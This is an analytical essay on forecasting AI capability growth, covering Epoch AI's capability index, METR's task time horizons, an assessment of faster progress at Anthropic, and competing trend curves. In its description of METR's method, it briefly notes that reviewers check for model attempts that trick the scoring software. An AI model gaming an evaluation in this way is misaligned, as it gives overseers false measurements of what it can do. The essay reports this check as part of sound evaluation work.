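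Six months is too short for such curves to move far apart. Suppose the index is rising by 14 points a year. One forecaster expects that pace to continue, while another expects it to increase by 4 points a year, every year. After h years their forecasts differ by

½ × 4 × h² = 2h²

The gap is half a point after six months, 8 points after two years and 32 points after four. Recent leading models have 90% ranges of about 2 or 3 points on either side of their scores, so nobody could detect a gap of half a point. Automatic ARIMA had the same problem with bitcoin prices.

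### A forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues tested how well a simple forecast would have predicted progress after the break. They fitted a straight line to the records up to the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. They deliberately chose the worst possible date, just before the first reasoning models, and every later record in their data came from a reasoning model. The line "slightly underestimated" the models that followed.

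Their other results give a rough idea of the size of the error. In their own search for a break, capability grew by 0.352 units a year before spring 2024. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record-holder in September 2024, and continuing at that pace until GPT-5 came out 1.13 years later gives

1.81 + 0.352 × 1.13 = 2.21

GPT-5 scored 2.65, so the forecast was too low by 0.44 units, or about 10 points on the ECI. That is half of the actual gain. OpenAI's o1 had already scored 2.28 in December 2024, almost eight months before the forecast expected a score of 2.21. On a benchmark with a slope of 5, a model forecast to score 50% would have scored 90%. (A line fitted in September 2024 might have been somewhat steeper, because it would have included the strong models of that summer, and the error would then have been smaller.)

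The naive forecast was 20 points too low, about twice as far off. The index rose by only 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extending that recent trend gives a forecast 17 points too low. The older data helped in this case because the index was nearly flat in the year before the break and then rose faster.

Much of the error came from the jump, and a forecaster could have corrected that part quickly by restarting from the latest record. At the old pace of 8.3 points a year, a forecast for November 2025 that starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 11 points below Gemini 3 Pro, the record-holder by then. A forecast that starts from o1 at the same pace is less than 3 points too low. A random walk with drift restarts from the latest record automatically.

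#### Detecting a speed-up in time

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect a speed-up soon after it began. They generated artificial benchmark results in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, fitted two connected lines, and counted the speed-up as detected when the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold. With moderate noise, detection took two to three months. Raising the noise from half its normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

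The method also raised many false alarms. In artificial data with a constant pace, it detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under some conditions. In the real data, it estimated that the pace had increased 1.95-fold in spring 2024, just short of the twofold increase that Ho and colleagues required. They recommend treating such an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

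### Models released in 2026

The faster pace can now be checked against models that Epoch AI hadn't seen when it published its analysis in December 2025. The table starts from Gemini 3 Pro, the highest-scoring model in that analysis, and adds 15.5 points a year for the faster pace or 8.3 for the slower one. All scores are from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, which put Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1.

| Date | Record on that date | Forecast at 15.5 points a year | Forecast at 8.3 points a year | Naive forecast |
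|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2026 | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 157.6 | 155.5 | 153.1 |
| 23 April 2026 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 159.7 | 156.6 | 153.1 |
| 9 June 2026 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 161.7 | 157.7 | 153.1 |
| 13 August 2026 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 164.4 | 159.2 | 153.1 |

The faster pace gave the best forecast on all four dates, with errors of at most about 2 points. Forecasts based on the old pace were 3 to 5 points too low, and the naive forecast was up to 9 points too low. This is good evidence that the change in 2024 was more than a one-time jump.

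The test covers less than nine months, and the four records are not independent. Epoch AI also re-estimates every model's score as new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro's score was 154.0 in December 2025, and a forecast starting from that figure would have been almost a point higher throughout.

Epoch AI's September update also found a steady pace. The 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 lie close to a straight line that rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The 6-point estimate is lower than December's 8.3, partly because the new series starts with GPT-4, which was well above its trend line. No model broke the record between 9 June and mid-August 2026, but there have been longer gaps, such as the more than three months between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

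The line reaches 169 when extended to early December 2026, with a 90% range of 165 to 175 for a new record-setting model. The range accounts for uncertainty in the scores and scatter around the line, but assumes that the pace won't change again.

### Anthropic since October 2025

A steady record for the whole industry can hide a change at one company, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found signs of one. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

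Anthropic has its own version of the index, AECI. According to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI uses the same kind of statistical model to combine internal and external benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

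Part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who follow only public models could therefore miss part of a speed-up, or detect it late.

Epoch AI's public scores also show faster progress. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic had not beaten Fable's score by mid-August, and extending the second period to then lowers the ratio to 1.4. An estimate based on a few months of data depends heavily on whether the period ends with a new record.

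#### Rival explanations

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, by helping with the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But other factors probably contributed to the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments on LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic may simply have had its reasoning-model speed-up later than OpenAI. When nostalgebraist split the public index by company, the break of 2024 turned out to be OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores showed no break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company had sped up once, and the industry record followed whichever was ahead. If both breaks came from large-scale reinforcement learning, there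 is less reason to credit coding assistants for Anthropic's, because the assistants of 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's.

These explanations imply different forecasts. If AI is speeding up its own development, the pace could keep rising as the models improve. A late switch to a new training method would raise the pace once and leave it there.

The change may also include a jump. Claude Mythos belongs to a larger family of models than Claude Opus, and *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. The redrawn trend fit the data quite well, although METR's evidence counts against a jump without any change of slope. The new trend in METR's graph rises by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the change. Growth at 1.63 times the old pace would be about 25 points a year, so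 the two forecasts would differ by only 4 points after a year.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. METR suggests the difference may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

#### The redactions

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence removed. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

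Anthropic had published its own estimate in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The small difference in wording gave readers a rather different impression of the same evidence.

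### Whether every point is the same size

A bitcoin price is measured in dollars, and a 10% rise means the same thing at any price. ECI points have no such unit, so saying that progress sped up from 8 points a year to 15 requires assuming that a point near 150 represents as much progress as a point near 120.

Benchmark results are good evidence that one model is better than another, but the distances between models depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve might fit the results about as well and space the models differently. Intelligence tests have the same problem, since nobody can show that going from an IQ of 85 to 100 is as large a gain as going from 130 to 145. The psychologist Joel Michell has criticised his field for assuming, without testing, that traits such as intelligence are quantities.

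Uneven spacing in a scale can make a steady trend appear to break. Suppose successive yearly records are 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140. If the scale is stretched twofold above 120, the same models score 100, 110, 120, 140 and 160. Their order hasn't changed, but the pace now appears to double after the third record.

Something like this could have happened in 2024, when many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared. In the fitted model, benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The fitting procedure pulls slopes towards zero to keep the estimates stable, and without that pull the newer slopes are about twice as steep as the earlier ones. If the larger difference is right, gains measured on the newer benchmarks are overstated by a factor of roughly 2/1.5, or 1.3, compared with gains on older ones. Correcting for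 this would reduce the 1.85-fold speed-up to about 1.4-fold.

The new benchmarks also tested skills that suited reasoning models, which could have raised those models' scores further. The break in METR's time horizons may not be independent confirmation, because METR's longer tasks may also separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than its shortest tasks do. WeirdML, a single benchmark whose tests had no such change, shows no break. This is consistent with a measurement error, but also with Epoch AI's explanation that developers hadn't trained for WeirdML's conditions.

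The best reply is to compare companies. If the scale is stretched above a certain score, every company should appear to speed up when its models pass that score. OpenAI's break came as the scores of its best models rose from about 130 to 137. Anthropic's best models crossed the same range between June 2024 and February 2025, but their pace hardly changed. Anthropic's top score rose at 12 points a year between February and October 2024, when it reached 134, and at 13.5 points a year over the next eleven months. Its pace rose sharply only above 147, a score that OpenAI had passed in April 2025 without speeding up.

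A fixed distortion of the scale can't easily explain both patterns, unless each company's real progress happened to slow down or speed up at the right moment to hide it. But the comparison covers few models and doesn't rule out distortions that differ between companies. For example, Claude models do better on programming than their overall scores predict, so adding programming benchmarks to the index would tend to raise Anthropic's scores more than OpenAI's.

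Unequal points are less of a problem for forecasting the index itself. A forecast that the record would reach about 162 by June 2026 can be checked regardless of how much capability a point represents, and the fitted curves can convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. The claim that AI progress nearly doubled in speed is harder to defend, because the size of the speed-up depends on the scale.

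## METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are measured in human working time, unlike ECI points, which have no such unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the time human experts need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Growth from one hour to two has a meaning outside the statistical model, so the trend is easier to interpret than an index, though not necessarily easier to forecast.

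### From task times to a 50% point

METR uses self-contained tasks that software can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, usually about four times in total, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

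Each AI model then makes six attempts at every task, and reviewers look for attempts in which it tricked the scoring software. The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

logit(p) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a human takes on the task, and p is the model's chance of success. The formula resembles the ECI's, with log₂ t in place of a benchmark's difficulty. At p = 50% the logit is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the t for which log₂ t = α/β.

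Suppose a model has a time horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6. The curve gives it a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 23% chance on a 4-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is 12 minutes, because the logit of 80% is 1.39, and 1.39/0.6 is 2.3 halvings from 60 minutes.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour time horizon means that a model has an even chance of success, on average, on tasks that take people two hours. The model itself usually finishes much faster, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, and someone who already knew the code would often have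 been faster.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates when it fits the time horizons. METR therefore found the steady growth on its chart rather than assuming it.

### Extending the trend of March 2025

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR published the first chart in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It showed that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They added that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but that estimate was based on only six models.

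The drift of a random walk fitted to this series depends only on the first and last models. The first was GPT-2, released in February 2019, with a time horizon of 2 seconds according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The last was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which METR put at 56 minutes. That is a 1,680-fold increase, or 10.7 doublings, in 72 months:

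72.3 / 10.7 ≈ 6.75 months per doubling

The table shows forecasts that start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assume either this pace or a doubling time of 4 months, the middle of the faster range. Each miss is in doublings, so a miss of 1 means the forecast was half the measured value.

| Model and release | Measured time horizon (95% range) | Forecast, 6.75-month doubling | Miss | Forecast, 4-month doubling | Miss | Miss of naive forecast |
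|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | about 5 hours (2.8–12) | 2.3 hours | 1.1 | 4.4 hours | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3–66) | 3.0 hours | 2.0 | 6.7 hours | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, by September 2026 | about 40 hours | 6.1 hours | 2.7 | 22 hours | 0.9 | 5.4 |

The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published two days after METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure in March 2026. The range for Opus 4.5 is from January, before the correction. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is much rougher. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives it only as about a work week, and METR measured it on a different set of tasks.

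Forecasts at the slower pace were too low every time, and the error grew, as happens after a change of slope. For Opus 4.6, the bottom of METR's range was 0.8 doublings above the slower forecast, while the 4-month forecast fell inside the range. All six trend forecasts beat the naive forecast by a wide margin.

#### How surprising the misses were

The series had grown unevenly before, so a miss of two doublings does not by itself prove a structural break. METR's original estimates include three versions of GPT-4 between the two endpoints. The first, from March 2023, had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes. A version from that November reached 8.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached about 9. Growth was well below average for over a year and then very fast.

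These uneven steps imply noise of about 1.1 doublings a year. With the drift estimated from six years of data, the error variance is σ²(h + h²/m), so the typical error is 1.1 doublings for February 2026 and 1.5 for September. The misses were each about 1.8 times the typical error, which is unusual but not extraordinary, especially since a noise estimate from four steps is very uncertain. A proper 95% range around a forecast at the old pace would have barely included both results.

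The same calculation for time horizons gives a ratio of yearly drift to yearly noise of 1.6, close to the ratio for hard disk costs. This explains why even forecasts that assumed the wrong pace of growth were much more accurate than forecasts that assumed none.

Restarting the extrapolation from newer models would have removed much of the error. Starting from Opus 4.6, the old doubling time of 6.75 months gives a forecast of a 24-hour time horizon in September 2026, which is 0.7 doublings too low instead of 2.7.

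#### Which models to start from

A shorter window could have given a better estimate of the pace, but the estimate was sensitive to small changes in the starting date. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the time horizon doubled every 5.7 months. Starting six months later, with GPT-4o, it doubled every 3.6 months, because this window leaves out half a year in which the longest time horizon hardly increased.

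Measurement error also matters far more in a short window. METR's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from 28 to 94 minutes. If the true value was 28 minutes, the doubling time rises from 6.75 to 7.4 months when measured since GPT-2, and from 3.6 to 5.9 months when measured since GPT-4o. This somewhat overstates the problem, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o attempted the same tasks and the errors in their estimates partly cancel. An analyst in early 2025 could have found the pace of the following eighteen months in the data, but had little reason to trust that estimate.

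In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for much faster progress, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over 2 hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

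### New tasks and a faster trend

METR revised the whole series in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on, switched to different software for running the tests, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

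| Period | Doubling time, original tasks (95% range) | Doubling time, revised tasks (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

These figures predate the March correction. A doubling time of 196 days means time horizons grow 3.6-fold a year, 131 days means 6.9-fold, and 89 days means 17-fold. The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it hadn't run on the revised tasks.

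Much of the speed-up since 2023 came from METR's revision of its tasks. The revision lowered the estimated time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214, although neither model had changed. The doubling time between those two models was 159 days on the original tasks and 109 days on the revised ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend.

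Changing the testing software had a smaller effect. On the original tasks, it lowered GPT-4o's time horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. On the revised tasks, it barely changed the time horizons of the three models that METR tested with both the old and new software.

#### The 16-hour limit

Adding more long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The top of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times on the revised tasks. But models soon became too capable for even the revised tasks to measure precisely.

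To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model often fails. If a model solved every task, the logistic curve would fit best with an infinite time horizon. Opus 4.6 came close enough to solving every task for this to be a practical problem. Cotra reports that it at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks, each estimated to take more than 8 hours.

Its 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. A single measurement this imprecise can't show whether the frontier is on its trend or half a year ahead of it.

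In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon estimates and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Near that limit, the central estimate can keep rising while its error range becomes too wide to be useful. This is harder to notice on a chart than a benchmark score that flattens.

#### The update of November 2026

METR published new estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The post's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and that the exponential trend had continued, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). This is between METR's two shorter-window estimates from January.

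The longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but the human times for them are less reliable. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. In the new suite, most human times are estimates. Paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task would be slow and expensive, and some of the experts would fail.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

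In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had to choose between extrapolating the trend since 2019 and a more recent trend. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured time horizon, at about 5 hours. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

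METR published its revised doubling times two weeks later. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 to the end of the year gives very different forecasts depending on which doubling time is used.

| Window | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 21 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 42 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 115 hours |

Cotra's median forecast implies a doubling time of 178 days, so Cotra gave most of the weight to the long window. The 80th percentile roughly matched an extrapolation of the trend since 2023. Changing only the window changed the forecast by a factor of more than 5.

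In early March, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Growth from 12 hours in February to 100 hours by year's end requires a doubling time of about 108 days or less.

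The measurement alone was weak evidence for so large a revision. The bottom of its range, 5.3 hours, was about the level of Opus 4.5, so the measurement barely ruled out no progress since that model. Cotra acknowledged that it was noisy, and relied partly on the long tasks that Opus 4.6 had solved and on projects in which AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler. Those projects would have taken a person weeks or months, although they were unusually well specified.

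The revision looks justified so far. By September, with almost four months left in the year, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of one work week had already reached Cotra's 80th percentile. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 85 hours by the end of December, 1.8 doublings above the January median and 0.2 doublings below the revised guess.

### Whether the pace changed

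The slope of the trend appears to change around 2024. The next table combines METR's original estimate for GPT-2, its January estimates for models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the later figures for Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Period | Growth in the time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – March 2023 | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 222 days |
| March – November 2023 | 3.5 to 3.6 minutes | almost no growth |
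| November 2023 – February 2025 | 3.6 to 60 minutes | 117 days |
| February 2025 – February 2026 | 1 to 12 hours | 97 days |
| February – September 2026 | 12 to about 40 hours | 121 days |

The pace roughly doubled sometime after November 2023 and has varied fairly little since, though the last two rows depend on very uncertain endpoints. The ECI's growth sped up by a similar factor at about the same time. In Epoch AI's comparison of curves, separate lines for reasoning models and other models also predicted time horizons better than a single line did.

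The date of the change is less certain. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time was 203 days from GPT-2 to the first GPT-4, 175 days between November 2023 and February 2025, and 115 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. Most of the speed-up on those tasks therefore came in 2025, as in Greenblatt's estimates, whereas on the revised tasks it came in 2024. An analyst looking for the cause of the speed-up could reach different conclusions depending on which version of the chart was current.

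#### Errors in the human times

METR's fits treat each human completion time for a task as exact, even when it rests on one or two successful attempts or on a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, which widened the ranges for individual time horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

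But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. As with estimates of training compute, an error that multiplies every value by the same factor does not change the growth rate.

An error that differs between short and long tasks would change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which the published data can't rule out. If so, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR recorded, and the time horizons of recent models would be too low. Experts who guess a task's length instead of timing it could err in either direction.

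METR's January figures give a doubling time of 116 days between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If the human times for tasks of several hours are half what they should be relative to those for short tasks, the true doubling time is 100 days; if they are double, it is 137 days. The doubling time would return to 196 days only if METR had overestimated the times for long tasks about sixfold relative to those for short ones. An error that large seems unlikely for tasks of a few hours, many of which people actually completed, but it is harder to rule out for the week-long tasks added in November.

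#### An easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a curve, shared by all models, that could bend but never fall. In one version, they also let individual tasks and families of related tasks be harder or easier than their length suggests.

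To avoid favoring the bent curve merely for being more flexible, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The bent curve had better average scores than the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for AI models than shorter ones. Elsewhere the curve is close to METR's straight line. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

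The leading models crossed this stretch between 2023 and early 2025, just when growth appeared to speed up, so the speed-up might be an artefact of easy doublings. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR also fits a straight line to tasks of every length, which smooths over the flat stretch. The published series therefore behaves more like a measure of ability than a time horizon, and a change in its pace probably reflects a change in the pace of ability.

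Later data support the same conclusion. Growth did not slow once models' time horizons passed 30 minutes, as it should have if easy doublings had caused the speed-up. The time horizon rose from one hour to about twelve in the following year, slightly faster than before. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

Their result is more worrying for forecasts beyond 30 hours, where METR had no tasks until recently. They see no reason why the relation between human time and difficulty should stay straight there. If difficulty rose more steeply with human time, progress would appear to slow even if models kept improving at the same rate, and if the relation flattened, progress would appear to accelerate suddenly.

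Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long software project divides fairly naturally. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a model that can reliably do 80 hours of work might, with good record-keeping, be able to do projects of any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. Still, going from a week to a month could require much less progress than going from an hour to four hours did. METR tries to limit the problem by excluding tasks that split into independent pieces, and would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks.

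### Work outside METR's tasks

A trend on tasks that software can score may not hold for other work. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, but at very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In some domains the method hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which the time humans take on a task poorly predicted AI success at understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues with a similar result for a broad range of labour-market tasks.

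For its November update, METR added a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff graded the designs and, Faisal reports, judged none good enough to use. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. This is progress, but a handful of tasks graded in broad categories isn't enough to estimate a doubling time.

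*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data that Google and OpenAI published on AI models doing their employees' real work. At a success rate of 80%, the time horizon was about 9 minutes in Google's data and, after an adjustment, about 16 minutes in OpenAI's. METR hadn't measured the same models, so Naam used their ECI scores to estimate their time horizons on METR's tasks. The estimates were roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

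Part of the gap may come from the 80% threshold. Some real tasks are impossible for anyone, because a file is missing or the request makes no sense, an objection Naam discusses. If 10% of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β at 0.6, that divides its 80% time horizon by 2.2. If 18% are impossible, the horizon is divided by 14, and at 20% no task is short enough for the model to reach the threshold. METR checks its tasks for such faults, but a company's everyday requests aren't checked. Still, impossible tasks could explain the whole gap only if their share were very close to 20%.

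A constant gap would not make a forecast of growth less accurate. If the time horizon on real work were always 33 times shorter than METR's, it would double as often and reach any given length about five doublings, or a year and a half, later. Naam argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's time horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from METR's trend. If that continues, METR's time horizon could keep growing exponentially for years while forecasts of real work based on it become steadily less accurate. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish whether the gap is widening, particularly as employees tend to give better models harder tasks.

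## Forecasts that assume a change of pace in advance

Forecasts that extended METR's old trend in time horizons were too low because growth sped up. A forecaster who expects another change of pace can build it into the curve before it appears in the data. In April 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* used a curve that steepens until it is vertical. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted one that levels off. Both curves can now be checked against later measurements.

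### A logistic curve with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's 50% time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max:

h = γ σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The S-shaped curve rises fastest at its inflection point. METR had concluded in 2025 that the inflection point of such a curve was far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

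A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the date of that point implies a ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. These models came out in April, July and August 2025. A straight line from o3 to Grok 4 passes through about 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, so the ceiling is twice that, or about 3.4 hours.

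METR had published an estimate above that ceiling on 19 December, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. The estimate was for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as the last model in their data. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives the model's time horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. That measurement alone couldn't refute the curve, because METR's range for Opus 4.5 in January extended down to 2.8 hours. But Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours, and GPT-6 Astra at about 40, which is 12 times the ceiling. METR's change of tasks explains only a little of this difference. It raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives 5.3 hours.

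A plain exponential that starts from GPT-5 and doubles every 6.75 months also did badly, though less so than the logistic curve. It gives 4.2 hours for February 2026 and 8.6 hours for September, too low by factors of about 3 and 5. The logistic curve was too low by factors of about 4 and 12, so assuming a slowdown made the September error about two and a half times as large.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logs

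Ge and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest squared error in raw time, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the times. A 30% error is 1.6 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 41 minutes for GPT-5. When errors are measured in minutes and squared, the GPT-5 error counts about 640 times as much, but on a log scale the two count equally. Ge and colleagues' curve therefore depends almost entirely on the eight models released from September 2024 on.

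Earlier models' time horizons hardly constrain a logistic curve when its error is measured in minutes. A curve with a ceiling of 3.4 hours and a midpoint in June 2025 that passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes gives the first GPT-4 a time horizon of about 5 seconds, while METR measured 5.4 minutes. The curve is too low by a factor of 65, but the miss is only about 5 minutes, so it adds little to the total error.

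The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so their typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to minimise this error, and that curve has an extra parameter. They also scored both curves on the data used to fit them. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

Using raw time isn't a mistake in itself. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" depends on the scale. On a scale of minutes, growth can be past its fastest point while the percentage growth rate is still high.

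An analyst could, however, have checked in 2025 whether percentage growth was following a logistic curve. On such a curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the start and reaches half its initial value at the midpoint. If June 2025 was the midpoint, doubling times should have lengthened throughout 2024 and 2025. Instead, they shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, according to estimates that ryan_greenblatt published six months before Ge and colleagues' paper.

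METR gives another reason for not fitting a logistic curve. The early part of the curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The three-wave model of bitcoin prices had the same weakness.

### A product of logistic curves

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason for the slowdown. They suggest that ordinary language models had largely stopped improving by late 2024 and that reasoning then kept growth going. They argue that reasoning was a new technology, and that new technologies tend to improve quickly at first and then level off.

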